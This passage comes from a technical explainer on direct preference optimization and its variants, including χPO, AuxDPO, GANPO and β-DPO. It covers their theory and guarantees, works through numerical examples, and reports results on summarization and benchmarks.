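$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(u-1)^2\big].$$

The combined penalty has $f(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}(u-1)^2 + u\log u$. The derivative of the first term is $u - 1$ and that of the second is $\log u + 1$, so $f'(u) = u + \log u$. The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), therefore changes one line of DPO. It replaces $\log u$ with $u + \log u$:

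$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[u_w + \log u_w] - \beta\,[u_l + \log u_l]\Big).$$

χPO also clips the expression inside σ to a fixed range, because $u$ can become enormous.

The extra $u$ limits how much more probable the ideal policy can make any response. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The ratios average 1 under the reference, so at least one response has $u \le 1$ and therefore $u + \log u \le 1$. No response's reward is more than $R$ above that one's, which means that $u + \log u$ is at most $1 + R/\beta$ for every response. If a response has become more probable, $\log u$ is positive, so $u$ itself is at most $1 + R/\beta$. The same argument for KL alone gives $\log u \le R/\beta$, so $u$ can be as large as $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$, the limits on $u$ are:

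| β | KL alone | KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 |

The two penalties are much more alike when a response becomes less probable. As $u$ approaches zero, $u + \log u$ is almost the same as $\log u$, so either penalty lets the ideal policy make a bad response exponentially rare.

The cap also applies to groups of responses, so it limits good behaviours that are rare in the reference. If the reference behaves in a certain way once in 1,000 responses, then at β = 0.05 the ideal policy can do so in at most 2.1% of responses, however good that behaviour is. With KL alone, it could do so in nearly all of them.

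χPO also penalises a joint fall in the pair's probabilities. With log-ratios of 2 and −1, the χPO loss is 0.31 at β = 0.1. Lowering both log-probabilities by 10 nats raises it to 0.55, whereas DPO's loss doesn't change. But once both responses are far below their reference probabilities, the added $u$ is negligible and a further joint fall costs almost nothing.

### Why the KL part must stay

For the chi-squared divergence alone, $f'(u) = u - 1$, which is −1 at $u = 0$. Because this value is finite, the ideal policy can give poor responses a probability of zero. In the earlier example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 0. At β = 1, a pure chi-squared penalty changes these probabilities to 0.44, 0.56 and 0.

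C would also get zero probability if its reward were −100, so its reward can't be recovered from the ideal policy, and the step that turns DPO's policy into a reward function fails. Adding the KL term makes $f'$ fall to minus infinity at zero, which keeps every probability positive and the rewards recoverable. This works for any positive weight on the KL term up to the weight on the chi-squared term, and Huang and colleagues' guarantee is the same for all such weights.

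### A wrong reward for a rare response

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. The learned reward has swapped the values of two rare responses, so it rates the bad one highest. The last two columns give the resulting policies at β = 0.2:

| Response | Reference | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 43.6% | 69.6% |
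| Rare, good | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Rare, bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 53.1% | 15.5% |
| Common, bad | 40% | 0 | 0 | 2.9% | 13.2% |

This mistake can happen because ten comparisons of responses drawn from the reference have about a 12% chance of including neither rare response. When they include neither, the data fit the true reward and the swapped reward equally well.

DPO makes the rare bad response the most likely. The DPO policy's average true reward is 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the reference and 0.36 for χPO. DPO also lowers the probability of both responses that could appear in the data, which is another way the likelihood displacement described earlier can arise.

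A larger β improves DPO's average reward, but it stays below χPO's. DPO's best average reward with the swapped values is about 0.34, at a β of about 0.55, while χPO reaches about 0.37 at a β of about 0.15.

If the learned reward is right, the comparison reverses, with DPO scoring 0.75 and χPO only 0.50. If both cases are equally likely, DPO averages 0.49 and χPO 0.43. The example therefore supports χPO only for someone who cares more about the case where the learned reward is wrong than about the average. For language models, though, that case is probably the more likely one, because a policy that searches a vast number of responses for the highest learned reward will tend to find ones whose rewards are too high.

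### What the chi-squared term guarantees

In offline reinforcement learning, "pessimism" means preferring actions whose value the data support over actions that might be better but are uncertain. A pessimistic method needs some measure of uncertainty, and the chi-squared divergence provides one. Write $e(y)$ for the error in the learned reward of a response, and let ε be its mean square on the reference's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on a new policy's responses satisfies

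$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures how well the reference's responses cover those of the policy. When the chi-squared divergence is larger, errors that were small on the training data may be large on the policy's own responses. Penalising this divergence therefore discourages the policy from relying on rewards that the data don't support.

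The KL penalty can be too small to offset reward errors on responses that are rare under the reference policy. In an example from Song and colleagues, the reference policy gives a response with probability 1 in 10,000, and the reward for that response is 10 too high. A policy that always gives this response has a coverage coefficient of 10,000. At β = 0.1, its KL penalty is only 0.92, while its chi-squared penalty is about 500.

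Huang and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for χPO. With high probability, χPO's true average reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs and grows with the square root of the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. This is called single-policy coverage because the data need to cover only the comparison policy well. In the four-response example, the policy that always gives the safe response has a coefficient of 2, so χPO can come close to its reward with little data. The policy that always gives the rare good response has a coefficient of 20, so coming close to its reward takes more data. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO instead depends on how well the data cover every policy the model could represent.

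The guarantee requires several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the responses in the pairs come from the reference.
- The model can represent the ideal policy for the combined penalty (this is called realisability).
- Differences in implicit reward stay within a fixed bound, which developers can enforce by clipping.
- β suits the comparison policy. With a β chosen without knowing which policy that is, the shortfall grows with the coefficient itself instead of its square root.

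The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the true rewards. At $R = 5$ this is about 22,000, and cancelling it would take about 500 million times as much data. Huang and colleagues note that this factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model and appears in earlier guarantees too. When one response almost always wins, the labels give little information about how much better it is. The guarantee is thus a reason to expect χPO to work better when coverage is poor, but its numbers don't predict how well a particular model will do.

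Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee for arbitrary preferences, including circular ones.

### Summarisation tests

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a fine-tuned Pythia 1B. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three random seeds:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
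|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

After one pass at β = 0.05, a standard setting for DPO on this task, the two methods are indistinguishable. DPO's win rate drops with more training and collapses at the smaller β, while χPO's stays near or above 50%. But χPO can also overoptimize. At β = 0.05, its win rate fell by about 8 points between the second and fourth passes.

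The results show that χPO is less sensitive to its settings than DPO, which matters because a developer can't always tell when to stop training. But the best χPO run beat the best DPO run by only 0.7 points, less than either run's standard error, so the results don't show that χPO produces a better model than well-tuned DPO.

Comparing the methods at the same β also gives χPO an advantage in the runs where DPO overoptimizes, because χPO's combined penalty is twice as strong as the KL alone for small changes from the reference, and stronger still for responses whose probability has risen a lot. Huang and colleagues report that χPO stayed much closer to the reference in KL at the same β. A comparison at equal KL would help show whether the chi-squared term leads to better changes or just fewer.

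### Why adding a supervised loss may not be enough

In 2024, three groups proposed the simpler change of adding an ordinary supervised loss to DPO as a form of pessimism. One of them, Fisch and colleagues, used a forward KL penalty, which is equivalent to such a loss on responses from the reference policy.

The idea starts from a contest between a policy and a reward function. Write $L(r)$ for the Bradley–Terry loss of a reward function on the data, and α for the weight of the pessimistic part. The aim is to find

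$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Big\{\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + L(r)\Big\}.$$

The inner minimum chooses a reward function that fits the data well but makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with the reference. A policy that does well even then doesn't depend on a lucky guess about responses outside the data. Solving this directly is hard for a language model. If one instead swaps the order, so that the reward function comes first and the policy responds to it, the formula for the ideal policy turns the problem into minimising

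$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

The second term is a supervised loss. But swapping the order may change the answer. Huang and colleagues explain that earlier proofs rule this out only if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The set of functions that neural networks of a fixed size can represent generally isn't convex.

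The four-response example shows why averages matter. Suppose the only available reward functions are the true one and the swapped one, and the data include neither rare response. The two functions then fit the data equally well. Their policies differ only in that the probabilities of the two rare responses are swapped. Those responses are equally likely under the reference, so the supervised loss is equal too. The combined loss is therefore the same for the right policy and the wrong one, whatever the value of α.

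If the average of the two reward functions were also available, it would give both rare responses a reward of 0.5. It fits the data just as well, and its policy has a lower supervised loss. At β = 0.2, that policy gives the safe response a probability of 79% and has an average true reward of 0.47, higher than either DPO or χPO with the swapped values.

Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to the example so that it covers every value of β. With $n$ pairs, the supervised version can fall short of a well-covered policy by an amount that shrinks only like $1/\log n$, while χPO's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 100 pairs to 10,000 halves $1/\log n$ but reduces $1/\sqrt{n}$ tenfold.

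This worst case, built from two reward functions and an unlucky tie, proves that a supervised loss can't guarantee protection. The loss can still help in practice, as in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, where adding one prevented the drop in refusals.

### Penalising uncertainty directly

Another form of pessimism estimates the uncertainty of each reward and subtracts it. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the KL but replace the reward $r$ with $r - c$, where $c$ is an uncertainty score, for example the disagreement among several reward models. Following the DPO derivation with this reward gives

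$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m + c_w - c_l\big),$$

where $m$ is the margin as before. An uncertain preferred response makes the expression inside σ larger, so the pair has less weight. In the earlier worked pair, the scaled margin was 0.3 and the weight 0.43. If the preferred response has an uncertainty of 1 and the rejected one has none, the weight falls to 0.21.

When both responses are equally uncertain, the two scores cancel and the pair keeps its full weight. To avoid this, Houliston and colleagues' main method multiplies each implicit reward by a factor that grows with that response's uncertainty. They tested it on GPT-2 Medium with Anthropic's comparisons and report that it performed better than DPO overall and gave better responses to prompts whose training pairs were uncertain.

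These scores reduce the influence of doubtful labels, but they apply only to responses in the dataset, so they don't directly discourage a policy from moving probability to responses that nobody compared. The chi-squared penalty is designed to discourage that shift.

### Whole responses or single tokens

Response length matters more for the chi-squared penalty than for the KL. Log-ratios add across tokens, so a KL penalty on whole responses equals the sum of the KL penalties at each token, averaged over text that the policy generates. The chi-squared penalty uses probability ratios, which multiply across tokens. If each of 50 tokens is 1.06 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, the whole response is 18 times as probable. With 500 tokens, it is about $4 \times 10^{12}$ times as probable.

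χPO's cap applies to the whole response, whatever its length. At β = 0.05 and $R = 1$, the limit of 21 allows a log-ratio of about 3 nats, or 0.06 nats per token for a 50-token summary and 0.006 for a 500-token chat response. Ziegler and colleagues allowed about 0.4 nats per token. A value of β that suits summaries may therefore leave a chat model almost unchanged, and χPO's summarisation results don't settle how well it would work on long responses.

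### Comparing internal representations

All these divergences compare the probabilities of strings, but different strings can mean the same thing. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" are both greetings but share no words, while "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter and means something else. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore penalise differences between the internal states of the policy and the reference in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*. Their method, GANPO, is named after generative adversarial networks.

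At each training step, GANPO runs the policy and the reference model on a batch of preferred and rejected responses and takes the vectors from their final layers. Calculating a KL divergence between these vectors would require their probability densities, which are unknown. GANPO instead trains networks called discriminators to tell the policy's vectors from the reference's. It trains the policy to make the vectors harder to tell apart while still minimising the DPO or SimPO loss. In the standard version of this adversarial training, the best possible discriminator gives a measure of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of vectors. GANPO uses a variant that trains more stably.

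The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for instruction-tuned models trained on UltraFeedback:

| Model | DPO | DPO with GANPO | SimPO | SimPO with GANPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.8 | 29.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.3 | 33.9 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

All four scores rose, by 0.7 to 2.2 points, with almost no change in response length. Each gain is small compared with the benchmark's sampling error, so their consistency is better evidence than any single result. Scores on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed. The difference was clearest at higher sampling temperatures. DPO's accuracy on a test of following precise instructions fell by nearly 20% between temperatures of 0 and 1, and GANPO's fell less.

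It isn't clear that closeness to the reference explains the gains. With Gemma, replacing the discriminators with a fixed squared-error penalty gave a length-controlled score of 27.0, and using a small network as the discriminator gave 27.5, both slightly below DPO's 27.8. Only a transformer discriminator improved on DPO. GANPO's discriminators also learn to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, so they may supply a second preference signal as well as a penalty.

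Like the DPO loss, GANPO uses only responses from the dataset, so it doesn't directly measure where else the policy has moved probability. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference represents language poorly, GANPO may keep the policy from moving far enough away to improve.

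## What happens when the model or the preferences do not fit DPO's assumptions?

When these assumptions fail, DPO can learn the wrong policy, even with unlimited and honestly labelled data. The network may be too limited to represent the ideal policy $\pi^*$, even though the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Or there may be no reward function that fits the preferences, in which case a larger network doesn't help. In both cases, β changes how far the policy moves from the reference policy but doesn't correct the mismatch.

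### When the network cannot express the true reward

Every policy has an implicit reward, so a network that can represent only some policies can express only some rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* works out what DPO does when the true reward isn't one of them. Suppose a fraction $p$ of labellers prefer one response in a pair, and the implicit reward predicts a fraction $q$. The average loss on the pair is

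$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|q).$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the labels, which no policy can reduce, and the KL here compares two yes-or-no distributions. DPO minimises the sum of $n\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ over all pairs, where $n$ is the number of times a pair occurs. If some policy brings every KL to zero, the counts don't matter. Otherwise some errors remain, and they fall on the pairs that occur least often.

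The paper's smallest example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise B's probability only by lowering A's. Apart from a constant, the implicit rewards are $t$, $-t$ and 0, where $t = \beta\theta$. Matching the true reward difference between A and C requires $t = 1$, between B and C $t = -2$, and between A and B $t = -0.5$.

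Suppose the dataset compares A with C 50 times and each of the other pairs five times, with labels in exactly the Bradley–Terry proportions. The loss is then lowest at $t = 0.40$, mostly to fit the comparisons of A with C. The resulting policy depends on β:

| β | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.347 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.99 |
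| 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

B is the best response, but DPO makes it less likely at every β. A large β reduces the harm only because the policy stays close to the reference. The average reward recovers at β = 0.1 because nearly all the probability goes to A, whose reward of 1 happens to equal the reference's average.

This is worse than likelihood displacement, because the better response also becomes less likely relative to the worse one. These are exact minimisers of the loss, so the optimiser didn't cause the problem. With the true reward and the same one-parameter policy, the original objective at β = 1 has its optimum at θ ≈ −1, where B has about two thirds of the probability and the average reward is 1.42.

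With equal counts, DPO moves in the right direction, to θ = −0.43 at β = 1. It moves in the wrong direction once the dataset compares A with C more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. The table's ratio of 10 to 1 is plausible, since independent samples from a model that gives B a probability of about 5% and splits the rest between A and C would produce it. So the failure can occur when the best response is rare in the data, even if the reference policy often produces it.

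The paper also uses the example to show that Song and colleagues' global coverage condition isn't sufficient, because a uniform reference covers every response. This is consistent with their guarantee, which also requires implicit rewards with a small average error. No value of θ achieves that here.

In this example, the set of rewards that the policy can express is the same at every β. For a neural network, the set varies with β because the log-ratios don't change in proportion to the change in the weights. When β is large, the policy stays so close to the reference that the changes are nearly proportional, and the set hardly depends on β. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference, which changes the rewards it can express, but the true reward may still not be one of them.

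### Adding the missing part of the reward

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra trainable number δ, which represents the part of its reward that the policy can't express. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \delta_w - \delta_l\big),$$

where $m$ is the margin. Without a constraint, the δ values could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

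$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x_i) = 0,$$

with the sum over all responses in the data and the gradient taken at the starting weights. Adding a δ that meets this condition to the reward doesn't change the direction in which the original objective would first move the weights, if the responses come from the reference.

In the example, the condition requires A and B to have the same offset δ. With offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 and implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, the totals are 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO fits every pair, so the counts no longer matter, and θ is −0.5 at β = 1. The policy then gives B a probability of 51% and has an average reward of 1.20. This is better than DPO but well short of the 1.42 that the policy could reach, because the guarantee for AuxDPO holds only when β is large. At β = 10, its θ of −0.050 is close to the optimum of about −0.053.

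The paper tests the method on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after training on UltraFeedback, or on MMLU-Pro questions with the correct answer as the preferred response:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
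| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

These gaps are too large for sampling error to explain. AuxDPO also had a bigger advantage when training updated only the last layer or a small adapter, as we would expect if the network's limits were the problem.

However, the theory fits large models less well than the example. AuxDPO adds two numbers per pair, usually far fewer in total than the network has weights, so the gradients are probably linearly independent. In that case, only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The version for large models penalises violations of the condition within each batch and has a safeguard to keep δ from shrinking to zero. So the gains may partly come from something other than the mechanism in the proof. For example, the model's accuracy on engineering questions rose from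 10%, no better than guessing, to 32% after AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback. A model learns little engineering from chat data, so the training may mostly have made it better at giving answers it had already learned.

### Whether a separate reward model helps

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage RLHF when each has unlimited data and exact optimisation. They score the final policies on the original objective with the true reward:

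| | Reward model can fit the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains $\pi^*$ | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class doesn't | Two-stage RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

RLHF does better in the lower left because it learns the right reward before the policy's limits matter. In the three-response example, a reward model with a separate number for each response would recover the rewards 1, 2 and 0 from the lopsided counts. Sampling new pairs from the current policy doesn't always help DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a case where online DPO, even with a carefully designed sampler, does no better than the offline version.

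But the same failure can occur with a reward model. Shi and colleagues prove that the two methods perform equally well when the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy. For example, a reward model restricted to $t$, $-t$ and 0 would also learn $t = 0.40$, and the policy trained on it would match DPO's.

They also explain why a policy may need a larger network than a reward model. Suppose a response has two tokens and its reward is 1 if the second token is good and 0 if it isn't. A reward model can ignore the first token. The policy can't, because its choice of first token $u$ affects which second token $v$ is likely to follow. It has to represent the value

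$$q(u) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|u)}\big[e^{r(u,v)/\beta}\big].$$

If the reference follows first token A with a good second token half the time, and first token B with a good one 1% of the time, these values are 0.93 for A and 0.54 for B at β = 0.1. The ideal policy then multiplies the reference's odds of A over B by about 50, although neither token affects the reward directly. At β = 1 the factor is only 1.8. A larger β requires a smaller change, but the policy still has to learn how the reference would continue every partial response.

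Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on safety preferences matched the table. RLHF beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect, while online DPO won when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was weak. The perfect reward model also judged the results, so RLHF's win in the first case isn't surprising.

More data does fix another weakness that Shi and colleagues describe. They prove that when only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, a reward model's squared error can shrink like $k\log d/n$ with $n$ pairs, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. The faster rate requires limiting how many features the reward model uses, which is generally impractical when $d$ is large. Their computationally efficient method has an upper bound of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO's lower bound applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$,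 where the efficient method's bound is larger, ignoring constants. The proof therefore doesn't establish an advantage for a practical method. In the GPT-2 experiments, though, ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards when there were few pairs.

### When no reward fits the preferences

Suppose 70% of labellers prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Under the Bradley–Terry model these log-odds would be differences in reward, and around any three responses such differences cancel:

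$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

The three log-odds sum to 2.54, so no reward function can produce them.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this sum into a measure of misfit called the triangle-curl. They draw three responses to a prompt independently from the distribution that produced the data, add up the log-odds around the triangle, square the sum and average over draws. This average, $I$, is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Any draw with a repeated response has a sum of zero. If A, B and C are equally likely, 6 of the 27 possible draws contain all three, so $I$ is 6/27 times $2.54^2$, or about 1.44.

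Raheja and Pochhi give two reasons why people's preferences may not fit a single reward. Different qualities can decide different comparisons, and different annotators can want different things. Three equal groups who rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB would together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one, even though each group is consistent. But disagreement between annotators can't explain the 70% cycle on its own. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so a mixture of rankings can't bring all three above 67%.

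Preferences can have a triangle-curl even when they aren't circular. For example, suppose 70% prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The order is clear, but under the Bradley–Terry model the first two percentages imply that 84% prefer A to C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting reward predicts 64%, 64% and 76%.

### Why a larger network does not help

Wills and colleagues measure the harm as excess loss, which is the DPO loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, including one that scores each pair directly instead of each response. Write $D$ for the mean squared gap between the reward differences that a network can express and those of the best-fitting reward. The network's lowest possible excess loss satisfies

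$$\text{excess loss} \le \frac{D}{8} + \frac{I}{24}.$$

The bound assumes that both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution, that swapping their order doesn't affect the preference, and that the log-odds have a finite mean square. The last condition rules out pairs on which everyone agrees. If, in addition, all the true and predicted probabilities lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ (this δ has nothing to do with AuxDPO's), there is also a lower bound:

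$$\text{excess loss} \ge \frac{\delta^2 I}{6}.$$

In the 70% cycle, the best-fitting reward predicts 50% for every pair. The excess loss is 0.082 on each comparison of two different responses, or 0.055 on average when a third of the draws pair a response with itself. The upper bound, with $D = 0$, is 0.060, and the lower bound, with δ just below 0.3, is 0.022. The bounds are much further apart when some preferences are nearly unanimous. At δ = 0.01, the upper bound is 2,500 times the lower one.

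Making the network deeper and wider reduces $D$, and Wills and colleagues prove that $D$ approaches zero if the best-fitting reward is smooth enough. Network size doesn't change $I$, which is a property of the preferences. A DPO model of any size has a single implicit reward for each response, so the reward differences around every triangle of responses sum to zero. Two-stage RLHF has the same limit if its reward model gives each response one score. IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption by using win rates as the reward.

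Changing β doesn't fix the misfit either, and a smaller β increases its effect on the policy. The DPO loss depends on implicit rewards, and for a network without capacity limits, the best-fitting rewards are the same at every β. In the cycle they are all equal, so with a uniform reference and equally frequent comparisons, DPO leaves the policy where it started at any β. In the example with a clear order, the fitted reward gap between A and C is 1.15, but the log-odds of their direct comparison are 0.85. This error of 0.30 multiplies the policy's odds of A over C by 1.4 at β = 1 and by about 21 at β = 0.1.

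The size of $I$ for real preferences is unknown. Wills and colleagues report no experiments and leave estimating it from data to future work. Estimating $I$ directly requires several labels for each of the three pairs in a triangle, but many datasets have only one labelled pair per prompt.

### What DPO can still claim

What Wills and colleagues call contextual preference accuracy is the accuracy of the implicit reward, or how often training has raised the preferred response relative to the other. Ties count as half. A low excess loss guarantees an accuracy close to the best possible:

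$$\text{best accuracy} - \text{accuracy} \le \sqrt{2\times\text{excess loss}}.$$

If 70% of labellers agree with the majority on every pair, the best possible accuracy is 70%. An excess loss below 0.02 then guarantees that the odds of the preferred response over the other rise more than half the time. When the excess loss is larger, the inequality may guarantee nothing. In the 70% cycle, DPO leaves the odds unchanged and its accuracy is 50%, although ranking the responses A, B, C would agree with about 57% of the labels.

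The preferred response can have the higher implicit reward and still be the less likely of the two under the policy, which is why Liu and colleagues' policies ranked fewer pairs correctly by likelihood than by implicit reward. Lowering β can narrow that gap.

High accuracy on the dataset's pairs doesn't guarantee a better policy either. In the three-response example with lopsided counts, DPO raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's in 64% of the comparisons (the maximum possible is 74%), but it lowers both the probability of the best response and the average reward.

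## How do beta-DPO and epsilon-DPO adjust beta during training?

β-DPO changes β from batch to batch, according to how far the policy already separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. ε-DPO changes β by about 1% for each pair and carries the average over to the next step. Both beat DPO in their developers' tests. When another group ran all three methods from a well-chosen starting value of 0.01, ε-DPO was level with DPO and β-DPO scored slightly lower.

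### Clear, subtle and mislabelled pairs

The optimal DPO margin already depends on how much labellers agree when each pair has many labels. But if a pair has only one label, the DPO loss is the same function of the margin whether the chosen response is obviously better, about as good as the rejected one, or labelled as preferred by mistake.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, tested whether the best β depends on how different the two responses in a comparison are. They trained Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic's preference data. The "low gap" version was the original data. For the "high gap" version, they kept each preferred response and replaced the rejected one with text from a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4B model's win rate from 42% to 33% on low-gap data,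 but a larger β helped on high-gap data.

The β-DPO paper argues that pairs of similar responses carry useful information, which justifies large updates, while pairs with an obvious winner add little and encourage overfitting. But its two datasets differ in more than the quality gap between responses. In the high-gap dataset, the rejected responses resemble what the model being trained would write, so lowering their probability may disturb its ordinary output more. That alone could make a small β risky.

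### Setting beta for a batch

β-DPO measures the gap of a pair by its implicit rewards, $M_i = \beta_0 m_i$, where $m_i$ is the margin and $\beta_0$ is the starting value of β. If $\bar M$ is the average gap in a batch and $M_0$ is a running baseline, the rule is

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\big[1 + a(\bar M - M_0)\big], \qquad M_0 \leftarrow 0.9\,M_0 + 0.1\,\bar M.$$

The scaling factor $a$ worked best between 0.6 and 1. At $a = 0$ the rule gives ordinary DPO.

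Before setting β, the method randomly selects 80% of the pairs in the batch, with probabilities that follow a bell curve centred on $M_0$, so pairs with extreme gaps in either direction tend to drop out. Wu and colleagues regard a very large positive gap as a sign that the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a very negative one as a possible labelling error.

Take a batch of five pairs with $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $a = 0.6$. Suppose the baseline was 0.5 and the running standard deviation of the gaps was 1. This batch has an average gap of 1.8, which moves the baseline to 0.63 and the standard deviation to about 1.11. The last column gives the height of the bell curve relative to its peak:

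| Margin (nats) | Gap $M_i$ | Relative chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 0.00001 |

The filter almost certainly drops the last pair. The other four have an average gap of 0.75, so β becomes 0.1 × [1 + 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.63)], or about 0.107. Without the filter, that outlier would have raised β to 0.170.

A larger β increases the gradient on pairs whose margins are still small, even though it is meant to make the update more cautious. For the pair with a margin of 6, raising β from 0.1 to 0.170 increases the gradient coefficient from 0.035 to 0.045. So a batch with an unusually large gap can produce a larger gradient than it would under ordinary DPO.

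The rule also doesn't fully match the experiment that motivated it. In that experiment, a dataset made up entirely of high-gap pairs needed a larger β. But the baseline $M_0$ follows the average gap, so on such a dataset $\bar M - M_0$ stays near zero. β then stays near $\beta_0$, so the developer still has to find a good $\beta_0$ for the dataset.

Batches from a shuffled dataset also have similar average gaps. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 64 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.125, and β varies by only about 0.0075 around 0.1. Every pair in a batch gets the same β, whether it is clear, subtle or mislabelled.

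### Why the rule works by batch

Wu and colleagues also tried applying the rule to each pair separately, and compared the two versions on different mixtures of high-gap and low-gap data. With 10% high-gap pairs, the win rate was 50.2% for DPO, 57.7% with a β for each batch and 49.2% with a β for each pair. With 40%, the win rates were 29.2%, 34.9% and 16.8%. They conclude that a separate β for each pair magnifies the effect of outliers.

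The formula suggests how this could happen. With $a = 0.6$, a pair whose gap is more than 1.67 below the baseline gets a negative β. At $\beta_0 = 0.1$ that is a difference of 17 nats in margin, which is not unusual. A negative β reverses the gradient, so training favours the rejected response. The margin then falls further, which makes β more negative. A floor on β would prevent this, but the published rule doesn't include one. Averaging over a batch makes a negative β much less likely.

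This result is therefore evidence against one formula for a per-pair β, not against per-pair β in general. In the mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, the batch version also recovered only a small part of what DPO had lost.

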